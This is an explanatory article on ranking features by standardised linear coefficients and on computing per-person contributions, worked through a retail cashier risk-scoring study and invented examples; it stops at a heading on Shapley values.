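# Explaining predictions to managers with linear coefficients and recursive feature elimination

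## Picking a few inputs to show a manager

A prediction model takes a row of numbers about a person, a loan or a machine and produces one estimate. The row can have dozens of inputs, but a manager who has to act on the estimate can look at only a few. Two simple methods choose those few. One ranks the inputs by the size of their coefficients in a linear model, which multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds up the results. The other, recursive feature elimination (RFE), repeatedly refits a model and drops its weakest input until only a handful remain. Both take little compute, and standard software includes them.

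Loss prevention in shops is a typical setting. Retailers collect figures on each cashier's sales, refunds and cancelled items to decide which cashiers to look at and why. Software for this is common. Appriss Retail's *Appriss Secure Exception-Based Reporting* ranks high-risk exceptions in a retailer's transactions and routes them to investigators. The vendor says more than 60 of the top 100 retailers use it.

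### The cashier study

Yang and Borowczak (2017), in *Predictive Liability Models and Visualizations of High Dimensional Retail Employee Data*, tried both methods on data about real cashiers. A major US retailer gave them records on 991 cashiers in ten regions. Each record had 28 measurements from daily operations, such as how many items the cashier voided and how many sales they rang up per day. It also had a risk factor, a number between 4 and 16 meant to express how much of a liability the cashier was to the store.

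A risk-assessment consulting firm had produced those risk factors using the retailer's existing method, in which analysts tune the weights by hand. The models in the study therefore learned to reproduce the consultants' scores rather than detect theft, which is harder to get data on.

Yang and Borowczak wanted to automate the scoring and to produce something a store manager could use. A manager reviewing employee records cannot sift through 28 columns. They hoped a short list of features would show which ones contribute most to an employee's assessed risk and let retailers collect less data, and that managers would use it to find areas where their employees could improve.

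Some vocabulary first, most of which Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also use. Each input column is a *feature*, and the quantity to predict is the *target*. Here there are 28 features, and the target is the consulting firm's risk factor. A linear model predicts the target as

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₈x₂₈

where the x's are one cashier's feature values and the b's are the *coefficients*, or weights, which the model learns from past records. Yang and Borowczak standardised the features beforehand, which means they put them all on a common scale, so that a count of voids and a sum of dollars have comparable coefficients.

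They fitted this equation in three ways. *Least squares* picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors on the training records. *Ridge regression* minimises that sum plus a penalty, α times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero. *Lasso* instead uses a penalty of α times the sum of their absolute values, which typically sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those features. Both penalties are meant to keep the model from fitting accidents in the training records, and a larger α makes them stronger.

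A model can fit its own training records well and still predict badly, so the usual test uses *held-out data*, records that played no part in the fitting. Yang and Borowczak trained on 90% of the cashiers and tested on the other 10%, about 99 people. For each model they reported the mean absolute error (the average size of a miss), the mean squared error and R², which compares the model's squared errors with those of a lazy rival who predicts the average for everybody:

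R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect model gets an R² of 1, and a model that predicts no better than the average gets 0. On held-out data, R² can also fall below zero when the average would have been the better guess, as Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) point out in *The out-of-sample R²*.

| Model | How it predicts | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Held-out R² |
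|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression, radial kernel | A curved function built from similarity to training records | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Random forest | The average of many decision trees | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| K nearest neighbours | The average score of the most similar cashiers | 0.85 | 1.17 | 0.46 |
| Lasso | Linear, some coefficients at zero | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Ridge | Linear, all coefficients shrunk | 0.82 | 1.46 | 0.32 |
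| Least squares | Linear, no penalty | 0.84 | 1.68 | 0.22 |
| Decision tree | One sequence of yes-or-no splits | 0.97 | 1.68 | 0.22 |
| Support vector regression, linear kernel | Linear, ignores small errors | 0.82 | 1.78 | 0.18 |

Predicting the average risk factor for each of these cashiers would have given a mean squared error of about 2.16. Least squares removes less than a quarter of that error, and the radial-kernel model removes nearly two thirds. All four linear models do worse than averaging the most similar cashiers. Yang and Borowczak suspect that the risk factor does not depend linearly on the features, which seems likely. The coefficients they later rank come from these linear models, which are among their weaker ones.

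Hawinkel and colleagues derived a standard error for held-out R². With 99 test records and normally distributed errors, it gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 either side of the estimate. The interval can be much wider. In one of their examples, predicting the length of husk leaves from gene activity in 60 maize plants gave an R² of 0.30, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.87. The cashier models were all tested on the same records, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. The radial kernel probably does predict better than least squares, but the gap of 0.04 between nearest neighbours and lasso could easily be noise.

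Lasso has almost twice the R² of least squares, yet its average miss is slightly larger, 0.86 points against 0.84. R² is based on squared errors, which give large misses more weight, so least squares must have made a few very big ones. Its total squared error over the test set is about 42 higher than lasso's, and missing a single cashier's score by six or seven points would be enough to produce that difference.

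Unless it is due to chance, a gap of that size is surprising for this amount of data. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, gives a formula for how much accuracy a least-squares model loses by estimating its coefficients from a limited sample. With 28 features and about 890 training records, the loss should be only about 3% of the unexplained variance if the data are balanced, meaning that no record lies far from the rest. The loss is larger when some records do. In a published dataset on smartphone behaviour, where most features were heavily skewed, Tipton found that it was between five and six times as large as in the balanced case. Counts of refunds and voids tend to be skewed in this way, with enormous values for a few people, which may explain part of the gap.

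Tuning may also have inflated some of the scores. Yang and Borowczak tuned α for ridge and lasso, and the number of neighbours for the nearest-neighbour model, but they don't describe a separate set of records for tuning. If they chose the settings that did best on the test cashiers, those three models' scores are somewhat too high.

Then come the short lists. Yang and Borowczak took the two features with the highest coefficients in each linear model:

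- Least squares: department sales item count, and department refunds item count.
- Lasso: number of sales per day, and number of item voids.
- Ridge: department sales total amount, and department sales item count.

The cashiers, the 28 columns and the target were the same each time, but least squares and ridge share only one of their two features, and lasso shares none with either. A manager with the lasso list would start looking at voided items, while a manager with the ridge list would see only two measures of how much the cashier sells. Yang and Borowczak suggest that lasso may have learned that many voids generally go with high risk, and otherwise leave the interpretation to experienced retail managers.

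### Three questions behind one list

Whether the three pairs contradict each other depends on what a short list is for. A manager could take it as an answer to any of these questions:

1. What does this model compute with?
2. What carries information about the target?
3. What would change the outcome if someone altered it?

The aims of the cashier study involve all three questions. Finding the features that contribute to an *assessed* risk is mostly about the model and the score. Collecting less data works only if the remaining columns carry the needed information. Helping employees improve requires that changing a feature has an effect. Coefficient ranking and RFE therefore need to be tested against each question separately, because a list of features that is right for one question may be wrong for another.

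*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes these distinctions precise by defining when a feature is *irrelevant*. For the question about the model, a feature is irrelevant if changing it never changes the prediction, which in a linear model means its coefficient is zero. This is the easiest of the three questions to settle, since anyone with the equation can check it. On this reading, the three pairs of cashier features do not conflict, because they describe three different equations.

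Some ways of explaining a prediction give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index. A method that follows the model's equation gives body mass index no credit, but a method that follows the correlations in the data gives it some, because it is correlated with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is right in general. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's actual model, while a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares very little about any particular equation.

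In terms of information, a feature is irrelevant if knowing it tells you nothing about the target. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between features that are informative by themselves and features that are informative once you already know the others. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and sets the target to 1 if they land differently and to 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps you predict the target, but the two together determine it. Redundant features can be informative alone but add little to each other. For example, the number of items a cashier sells and their total value could be redundant, since they presumably rise and fall together. There is therefore no single answer to which columns carry information, and a retailer who wants to stop collecting some of them needs to know which sense they mean.

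Haufe and colleagues show that even in a linear model, a feature can have a large coefficient without having any connection with the target. According to *Feature salience* (2026), many developers and users of explanation methods believe that highly ranked features are always informative. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age, which requires giving age a coefficient. Age then appears on the list of important features although the disease is equally common among young and old. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Removing it would make the predictions worse, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from its coefficient that older patients were at greater or lesser risk.

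Managers tend to care most about what they could change to affect the outcome, which is the question a prediction model is least suited to answering. For this question, a feature is irrelevant if intervening to change its value would not affect the outcome. *FADO* (2026) distinguishes ranking the features a model uses from ranking the features to intervene on.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers to a business, so they could check a model's explanation against the true causes of renewal. They trained the model to predict who would renew and ranked its eight features with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. The model was a collection of small decision trees, but linear models have the same problem. The top three features were the discount a customer received,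 the advertising money spent on them and the number of bugs they reported.

Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation, so they knew the true effects of bug reports, discounts and advertising, and the model's results for all three would have misled a manager. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, because heavy users who need the product both report more bugs and renew more often. Reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal slightly less likely. Discounts helped a little, but they looked harmful because the sales force gave them to customers who were already lukewarm. Advertising had no effect, but it looked useful because it was correlated with heavy use and recent upgrades, which did matter. One feature, the state of the regional economy, did come out with roughly its true effect, because it varied independently of everything else. The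 model was still fine for forecasting next year's revenue, and Dillon and colleagues say clearly that none of these problems count against using it for that.

That exception fits a more general result from Raskutti and colleagues, who prove that a feature carries information by itself exactly when it has a causal effect, provided that chance decides each person's value of the feature, as in a randomised trial. They also give conditions under which the question about the model and the question about information agree. Roughly, the features must determine the target exactly, and the other features must not already determine the one in question. A score that a consulting firm calculates by a weighting scheme might come closer to the first condition than most targets do. But the number of items a cashier voids depends on the store, the shift, the customers and the cashier's experience, as well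 as on whatever dishonesty the risk factor is supposed to pick up, so it isn't randomised.

With staff scores, "the outcome" can mean either the score or what the score is meant to measure. If the consulting firm's method counts voided items against a cashier, then a cashier who voids fewer will get a lower risk factor. But the store may not lose less money, because someone set on stealing could switch to refunds. Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, describes the same gap at a Domino's in North Texas, where an app scores every delivery trip from 0 to 100 on factors including acceleration, braking, cornering and speed, and managers write up drivers who fall below 85. A driver there, Corrin Kearney, said that the app takes points off for braking suddenly to avoid a collision. Braking less would raise the score but could make a collision more likely.

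## Ranking inputs by their standardised coefficients

Coefficient ranking takes four steps:

1. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread around the mean.
2. Fit the linear model to the standardised features.
3. Sort the features by the size of their coefficients, ignoring the sign.
4. Keep the top few.

Step 3 ignores the sign because a feature can affect the score as much by lowering it as by raising it. *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) describes the resulting number as a commonly used measure of importance in linear models.

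Step 1 is there to get rid of the units. Rousseeuw (2025), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a formula for a car's horsepower:

horsepower = 2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × engine displacement − 206.9

Top speed is in miles per hour, length in metres and displacement in cubic centimetres. Length has by far the largest coefficient, but only because a metre is a big difference between two cars. A one-standard-deviation difference in length changes the prediction by about 6 horsepower, compared with 68 for top speed and 92 for displacement.

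With least squares, nobody has to refit the model to get these figures. If a feature x has mean m and standard deviation s, its standardised version is z = (x − m)/s. Then x = m + sz, and its term in the formula becomes

bx = b(m + sz) = bm + (bs)z

The constant bm becomes part of the intercept, and the coefficient of z is bs. The standardised coefficient is therefore the raw coefficient times the feature's standard deviation.

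Some software also divides the coefficients by the standard deviation of the target. This scales them all equally, so their order stays the same, but the numbers become harder to interpret. *Supplemental Notes on Standardized Coefficients*, a course handout from the University of Notre Dame, works through an example with the incomes of 20 people. Each additional year of education is associated with $1,933 more income, and the standard deviation of education is 4.48 years, so the standardised coefficient is $8,657. For job experience it is $3,546. Standardising income as well turns these into 0.88 and 0.36, but the handout presents the dollar figures as preferable.

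### A cashier formula with three features

Suppose a retailer scores its cashiers with this invented formula, in which night shift is 1 for cashiers who work nights and 0 for everyone else:

score = 8 + 0.5 × voids + 0.02 × refund dollars + 1.2 × night shift

The table gives the standardised coefficients in two regions that differ only in how much the number of voids varies.

| Feature | Raw coefficient | Standard deviation, region A | Standardised coefficient, region A | Standard deviation, region B | Standardised coefficient, region B |
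|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voids | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Refund dollars | 0.02 | 60 | 1.2 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Night shift | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

The order by raw coefficient is night shift, voids, refunds, and standardising reverses it in region A. The raw order is not very informative because it depends on the units. If a retailer recorded refunds in hundreds of dollars, the raw coefficient would be 2 and refunds would move from last to first, but the standardised coefficient would still be 1.2.

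In region B, voids rank first. The managers of the two regions get different rankings even though the formula is the same and two cashiers with identical records get identical scores in either region. Yang and Borowczak's cashiers came from ten regions, so a ranking based on all of them together may be wrong for any one region.

### Effect or spread?

King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, objects to standardised coefficients because they can change with the spread of the data even when the slope does not. King starts with three observations of a feature, 2, 4 and 4, and target values of 5, 5 and 6. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.25, and with both variables standardised the coefficient is 0.50. King then adds a fourth observation that lies exactly on the line, with a feature value of 20 and a target value of 9.5. The slope is still 0.25, but the standard deviation of the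 feature rises from 1.16 to 8.39 and the standardised coefficient nearly doubles. If only the feature is standardised, the coefficient increases about sevenfold, from 0.29 to 2.1.

King argues that researchers usually want to know the relationship, or the relationship and the spread separately, and that a standardised coefficient mixes the two. In the same year, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) put the objection to epidemiologists in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, criticising the use of these numbers as measures of effect. If each cigarette does the same harm in two towns but the amount people smoke varies more in one, the standardised coefficient will be larger in that town, even though a smoker in either would benefit equally from giving up one cigarette. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* also advises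 against using standardised coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations.

King also argues that standardising adds no information, so it can't make two features comparable if they weren't already. In an invented equation for visits to the doctor, each apple eaten per week lowers yearly visits by 1.5 and each orange by 0.25. Someone who can afford only one piece of fruit should choose the apple. But if apples cost 50 cents and oranges 5, a dollar buys either two apples, which save 3 visits, or 20 oranges, which save 5. Both comparisons make sense because they have a common unit, a piece of fruit or a dollar. There is no such unit for apples and a patient's opinion of doctors, and dividing by standard deviations doesn't create one. Similarly, a retailer choosing between training cashiers on voids and training them on refunds would want to know the improvement per hour of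 training, which the standard deviations don't measure.

This objection seems right for anyone who wants to change something, but it is less convincing when the ranking is only used to describe why scores differ within one population. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) points out that a variable can have a large effect on a hypothetical input and still have little importance for a typical one. Night shift, for example, adds 1.2 points, but only one cashier in ten works nights (a standard deviation of 0.3), so it can't explain much of the difference between most pairs of cashiers.

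*Ratings and rankings* (2011) defines the importance of a feature in a weighted-sum score as the share of the score's variance that one could expect to remove by holding that feature fixed. If the three cashier features are uncorrelated, the variance of the score is the sum of the squared standardised coefficients. In region A that is 1.00 + 1.44 + 0.13 = 2.57, of which voids account for 39%, refunds for 56% and night shift for 5%. In region B, voids account for 72%. The scores vary for different reasons in the two regions, so correct descriptions of them must differ too.

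According to Grace and Bollen (2005), in *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*, Sewall Wright built his method of path analysis on standardised variables in 1921, John Tukey criticised the practice in 1954, and Wright was still defending it in 1960 as a different way of interpreting the same results. Lowell Hargens argued in 1976 that standardised coefficients are appropriate when the theory is about the relative variation of the features, which is close to the defence above. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, concedes that standardising doesn't solve the causal problem or the problem of comparing datasets, but still recommends a version of it as a routine aid to understanding a model whose features have different units.

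A manager who asks why the scores in a region differ should therefore get a list that takes spread into account. A manager who asks how many points a cashier would lose by voiding one item fewer should get the raw coefficient, which is 0.5 in both regions. A retailer who wants to stop collecting some columns needs neither the list nor the raw coefficient. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) asks what purpose a feature is meant to be important for, and recommends comparing the model's accuracy with and without the feature if the purpose is prediction.

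### Yes/no features and categories

The standard deviation of a yes/no feature coded as 1/0 is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of records with a 1. It is 0.5 for an even split and 0.3 when p is 10%. If half the cashiers worked nights, the standardised coefficient of night shift would rise from 0.36 to 0.6. A rare feature can therefore rank low even when its effect is large. Suppose the formula also added 5 points for a previous written warning, and one cashier in a hundred had one. The warning's standardised coefficient would be about 0.5, well below those of voids and refunds.

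King advises against standardising yes/no features because the result depends on the feature's mean as well as its effect. The Notre Dame handout mentions a simpler reason why many analysts don't standardise them, which is that a person either works the night shift or doesn't, so an increase of one standard deviation has no practical meaning. But leaving these features at 0 and 1 while standardising everything else favours them in the ranking. Night shift would keep its 1.2 points, level with refunds and ahead of voids.

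Gelman's solution is to divide numerical features by *two* standard deviations. A change from 0 to 1 in an evenly split yes/no feature is two standard deviations, so the rescaling makes a one-unit change in a numerical feature equally wide, roughly from a low value to a high one. In a regression of Americans' party identification on their backgrounds, the raw coefficient for being Black was −0.98, twice the size of the 0.49 for parents' party. But parents' party was measured on a scale of several points, and after rescaling its coefficient was 1.66.

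In the cashier formula, dividing the numerical features by two standard deviations gives coefficients of 2.4 for refunds, 2.0 for voids and 1.2 for night shift, which is left unscaled. Dividing by two standard deviations instead of one doubles every numerical coefficient, so the order among numerical features can't change, but yes/no features move relative to them. Night shift's coefficient is 30% as large as that of refunds if the analyst standardises everything, 50% by Gelman's method and 100% if the analyst standardises only the numerical features. Gelman notes that two standard deviations come to only 0.6 for a yes/no feature with a 90–10 split, so leaving it unscaled still gives it a larger coefficient than scaling it would, and one could argue that a full comparison of 0 with 1 overstates the importance of a rare group.

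Software usually turns a feature with more than two categories into several yes/no columns, one for each category except a baseline. The coefficients of these columns depend on which category is the baseline. Rousseeuw predicts the fuel consumption of 297 cars, in gallons per mile, from their weight, acceleration, fuel type and drive type (front-wheel, rear-wheel or four-wheel). With four-wheel drive as the baseline, the coefficients are −0.0029 for front-wheel drive and −0.0003 for rear-wheel drive. With front-wheel drive as the baseline, they would be 0.0029 for four-wheel drive and 0.0027 for rear-wheel drive, and the predictions would be the same. An analyst who ranked the columns separately could therefore move rear-wheel drive up or down the ranking by choosing a different baseline.

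Rousseeuw adds up the contributions of all the columns belonging to one feature, so that each car has a single contribution from its type of drive, and takes the standard deviation of those sums across cars. For type of drive, this is 0.0014 whichever category is the baseline, compared with 0.0045 for weight, 0.0043 for acceleration and 0.0041 for fuel type. The same calculation gives the absolute value of bs for a numerical feature, so all the features are on one scale. Grouping also works for a feature that enters the formula more than once, for example as both age and age squared. If the cashier study included region as a feature with ten possible values, an analyst would need to combine nine columns before ranking it.

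### Skewed features and outliers

A standard deviation summarises spread well when many records lie about that far from the mean, which may not be true of refunds and voids. If 99 of 100 cashiers refunded $50 and one refunded $650, the standard deviation would be almost exactly $60, so refunds would have the same standardised coefficient of 1.2 as before and come first in region A. But they would distinguish only one cashier from the other 99, who would all get the same number of points from refunds. Without that cashier, the standard deviation would be zero and refunds would drop to the bottom of the list.

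Rousseeuw assumes that the analyst has already dealt with outliers, and plots the distribution of each feature's contributions so that skewed features and extreme values are easy to see. Friedman and Popescu cap extreme values before fitting, and suggest replacing anything below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th with the value at that percentile. Capping makes the ranking less sensitive to outliers, but a retailer looking for theft might not want it, because the cashier with $650 of refunds could be the one to investigate.

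Another option is to multiply the raw coefficient by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which ignores the extremes. *Alternative Standardizations of Regression Coefficients* (2002), a course page from the University of North Carolina, compares this with using the standard deviation in a regression with three features. With standard deviations, the feature labelled OUTRATIO ranks first, at 9.62 against 9.41 for POP. With interquartile ranges, POP ranks first, at 12.75 against 12.03. With the full range from minimum to maximum, OUTRATIO ranks first again. This suggests that the two features are about equally important, which a ranked list hides. The third feature is far behind on every scale.

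The interquartile range is useless for rare yes/no features. If one cashier in ten works nights, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the night-shift feature are both 0, so the feature would get zero importance, however large its coefficient.

### Meaningful units and Bring's correction

An analyst who knows the subject can pick the comparisons by hand. Gelman mentions round numbers, such as ten years of age, and pairs of reference points, such as the incomes at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Someone has to choose a comparison for every feature, which is a lot of work with 28 columns but feasible for a short list of five.

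Grace and Bollen suggest using a *relevant range*, the span of values that matters for the question. Their example is plant cover at 90 sites in California after wildfires, with some of the relationships altered for illustration. For elevation, they chose the 1,165 metres between their lowest and highest sites. Moving up through that range raised plant cover by 21.9% of its own relevant range, while going from the mildest to the most severe fire lowered it by 19%. They found no reliable difference between the sizes of these two effects. The researcher still has to defend the choice of range, but readers can see it and disagree.

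Bring (1994), in *How to Standardize Regression-Coefficients*, argued that standardising a coefficient by the feature's ordinary standard deviation is inconsistent. The coefficient gives the change in the prediction when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, but the ordinary standard deviation measures how much the feature varies when the others vary too. Bring proposed using the feature's standard deviation conditional on the other features instead.

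Hess, in *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, sets out the algebra. Let R²ⱼ be the share of feature j's variance that a linear regression on the other features accounts for. Apart from a factor that is the same for every feature, the corrected coefficient is

bⱼ × sⱼ × √(1 − R²ⱼ)

In least squares, the *t-statistic* of a coefficient is the coefficient divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Writing out the standard error shows that the t-statistic is Bring's corrected coefficient multiplied by a factor common to all features. Ranking by Bring's corrected coefficients is therefore the same as ranking by the absolute t-statistic, which ordinary regression software already prints.

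Suppose that in region A, refunds have a correlation of 0.6 with night shift, and voids are uncorrelated with both. Then R² is 0.36 for refunds, and their corrected coefficient is 1.2 × √0.64 = 0.96. The coefficient for voids stays at 1.0, so voids now rank first. If no features are correlated, the correction changes nothing.

Ranking by t-statistics also has problems. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) calls it a natural choice for linear models but less useful when a feature appears in several terms, because each term has its own t-statistic. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) notes that t-statistics rank features in the same order as partial correlations, which measure the association between a feature and the target after accounting for all the other features. This association is reasonable to rank by, but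 it doesn't measure how much the feature changes the predictions. King's objection also applies, because the ranking still depends on the spread of the sample.

### Why penalised models need scaling before the fit

Least squares gives the same standardised coefficients whether the analyst standardises the inputs before fitting or multiplies the coefficients by the standard deviations afterwards. Lasso and ridge may not, because their penalties depend on the sizes of the coefficients, which depend on the units. In the cashier formula, the effect of refunds is 0.02 per dollar, which is 0.0002 for each cent or 20 for each thousand dollars. Lasso's penalty on the same effect is therefore 100,000 times as large with refunds in thousands of dollars as in cents. A lasso model fitted with refunds in thousands of dollars might drop them altogether, and multiplying their zero coefficient by a standard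 deviation afterwards would still give zero.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted lasso to four real datasets, once with standardised features and once with each feature divided by its largest absolute value. They tuned the penalty by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest. In the triazines dataset, the five largest coefficients under standardisation were all exactly zero under the other scaling. In another dataset, a1a, the top five features all stayed in the model, two with almost the same coefficients and three with coefficients more than a quarter larger. How much the choice of scaling matters therefore depends on the data, and an analyst won't know without trying both.

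Standardising removes the effect of the units, but lasso still doesn't treat all features alike. Larsson and Wallin show that, with uncorrelated features and no noise, lasso subtracts the same amount from the size of every standardised coefficient and sets to zero any smaller than that amount. If it subtracts 0.3 in region A, refunds go from 1.2 to 0.9, voids from 1.0 to 0.7 and night shift from 0.36 to 0.06. In the original units, the effect of night shift falls from 1.2 points to 0.2, a loss of five sixths, while refunds lose only a quarter of their effect. If lasso subtracts 0.4, the night shift coefficient becomes zero. Under the same conditions, ridge multiplies all the standardised coefficients by the same fraction, so their order and proportions stay the same.

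A rare yes/no feature has a small standard deviation, which lowers its place in a lasso ranking and also makes lasso shrink its raw coefficient more. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing yes/no features by their variance, p(1 − p), instead of their standard deviation removes the extra shrinkage, but the estimates then vary more from sample to sample. An analyst who does this can still convert the fitted coefficients back to the original units and multiply them by the features' standard deviations for the ranking.

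### When the ranking is sound

Grace and Bollen give three conditions for treating standard deviations as comparable: a sample large enough to estimate them consistently, normally distributed features, and equal variances in any samples being compared. The third condition doesn't matter to a retailer who ranks features for one region and uses the ranking only there. Normality is probably stricter than necessary. The ranking requires that many cashiers differ by about one standard deviation, which wasn't true of refunds in the example with one large outlier.

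The formula also has to be linear, and the analyst has to combine all the terms that belong to one feature. The features should be at most weakly correlated, because few real cashiers would otherwise differ in one feature and match on the rest.

None of these conditions requires the model to predict well. Rousseeuw takes the formula as given and does not use the observed outcomes. A ranking can therefore be a good description of a poor model, such as Yang and Borowczak's least-squares model.

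Even when all the conditions hold, small gaps between standardised coefficients mean little. In region A, refunds rank above voids, at 1.2 to 1.0, but the order would reverse if the standard deviation of voids were 2.5 instead of 2. Grace and Bollen recommend always publishing the raw coefficients together with the standard deviations or ranges used to scale them. The manager of region B could then substitute the local standard deviation of 4 for voids and see that they come first there.

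## From a model-wide ranking to the reasons for one person's score

A ranking by standardised coefficients is the same for everyone. In region A of the cashier example, a manager would see refunds first, voids second and night shift last, even for a cashier who has never refunded anything. The ranking explains why scores differ across the region, but a cashier with a high score wants to know what raised their own score.

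Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, interviewed union representatives from eight British call centres about software that rates the sentiment of calls with customers. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation, and they didn't know how to raise them again. The representatives said these ratings could change variable pay by up to 40%. If the score comes from a linear model, simple arithmetic is enough to find which inputs lowered it.

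### Contributions

A feature's *contribution* to one person's score is its coefficient times the distance of that person's value from the average:

contribution = coefficient × (value − average)

The contributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score. If the person's values are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the averages are m₁, m₂ and so on, then

(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …) − (b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …) = b₁(x₁ − m₁) + b₂(x₂ − m₂) + …

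The intercept b₀ cancels, leaving the sum of the contributions. The second bracket is the average score because the average of everyone's scores under a linear formula equals the score of someone with average values.

The cashier formula was

score = 8 + 0.5 × voids + 0.02 × refund dollars + 1.2 × night shift

Suppose cashiers in region A average 3 voids and $100 of refunds, and one in ten works nights, so the night-shift variable averages 0.1. The average score is then 8 + 1.5 + 2 + 0.12 = 11.62. The table compares two cashiers against that average.

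| Feature | Coefficient | Average | Night cashier's value | Contribution | Day cashier's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voids | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | +2.0 |
| Refund dollars | 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | −1.2 |
| Night shift | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1 | +1.08 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Score | | 11.62 | 12.7 | +1.08 | 12.3 | +0.68 |

The night cashier scores 1.08 points above average entirely because of the night shift feature, even though that feature comes last in the model-wide ranking. A manager who checked the top two features in that ranking, refunds and voids, would find nothing unusual about this cashier.

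The day cashier's voids add 2.0 points, while low refunds subtract 1.2 and working the day shift subtracts 0.12, so the score is 0.68 above average. If the manager saw only the reasons that raised the score, the list would contain one item worth almost three times that gap. Contributions that lower a score therefore belong on the list too. They can even give an unusual record an average score. A day cashier with 7 voids and $6 of refunds scores exactly 11.62, the average, because the contributions of +2.0, −1.88 and −0.12 cancel.

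Contributions are easy to put into words. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) gives the example of a house whose above-average size raised its predicted price by 50,000 and whose excellent location raised it by another 30,000. Contributions also don't require standardised features, because changing a feature's units has opposite effects on its coefficient and its distance from the average, which cancel out.

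The model-wide ranking and the individual contributions are closely related. Friedman and Popescu point out that if you square a feature's contributions, average them over everyone and take the square root, you get the size of its standardised coefficient. For night shift, one cashier in ten has a contribution of +1.08 and the other nine have −0.12, so the result is

√(0.1 × 1.08² + 0.9 × 0.12²) = 0.36

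which is the figure in the ranking. No cashier has a contribution of 0.36. It is a compromise between a large effect on a few people and a tiny effect on everyone else.

The two kinds of list differ most on rare features. The written warning in the earlier example had a standardised coefficient of only about 0.5, but it contributes 5 × (1 − 0.01) = 4.95 points to the score of a cashier who has one and is probably the main reason for that score. Friedman and Popescu note that, conversely, a feature nearly everyone has matters most for the few who lack it. If nine cashiers in ten worked nights, the day cashier's shift would contribute −1.08 points to their score.

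They also suggest an option in between: averaging the sizes of the contributions over a selected group, such as the people with the highest predictions. This would suit a manager who reviews only the top scorers. Written warnings would be much more common among cashiers in that group than in the region as a whole, so the warning would rank higher.

### Compared with whom?

A manager could also use a reference point other than the average, such as the best possible record or the records of people whose scores were just good enough to avoid a review. The calculation is the same, with the reference values in place of the averages, and the contributions add up to the gap between the cashier's score and the reference score.

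In this formula the best score is 8, for a day cashier with no voids and no refunds. For the last comparison, suppose the retailer reviews anyone who scores 12 or more. Many different records would score exactly 12, so the threshold alone can't determine how much each feature contributed. The analyst has to pick a record to represent the threshold, for example the average of the cashiers just below 12. Suppose they average 4 voids and $90 of refunds, and one in ten of them works nights, which gives a score of 11.92.

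| Reference | Reference score | Day cashier: voids, refunds, night shift | Night cashier: voids, refunds, night shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cashier | 11.62 | +2.0, −1.2, −0.12 | 0, 0, +1.08 |
| Best possible record | 8 | +3.5, +0.8, 0 | +1.5, +2.0, +1.2 |
| Cashiers just below the threshold | 11.92 | +1.5, −1.0, −0.12 | −0.5, +0.2, +1.08 |

For the day cashier, voids are the main reason whichever reference is used, but refunds count in the cashier's favour unless the reference is the best possible record, when they count against. The night cashier's reasons change more. Night shift is the only reason when the reference is the average, and the smallest of three when it is the best possible record. When the reference is the cashiers just below the threshold, the night cashier's voids count in the cashier's favour.

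All of these figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The average is the natural comparison for explaining why someone scores higher than their colleagues, while the group just below the threshold is better for explaining why the retailer picked someone for review. The best possible record seems the least useful comparison for a manager, because it treats every ordinary refund as a fault, and expecting a shop to have no refunds is unrealistic.

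The reasons also depend on which colleagues the cashier is compared with. If other night cashiers have the same average voids and refunds, the night cashier's score is average for the night shift and there is nothing to explain. The retailer should decide whether a cashier is responsible for the 1.2 points that come with working nights, but choosing a comparison group can settle that question without anyone noticing. Whoever prepares the list should therefore state the comparison group next to the reasons.

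### Shapley values

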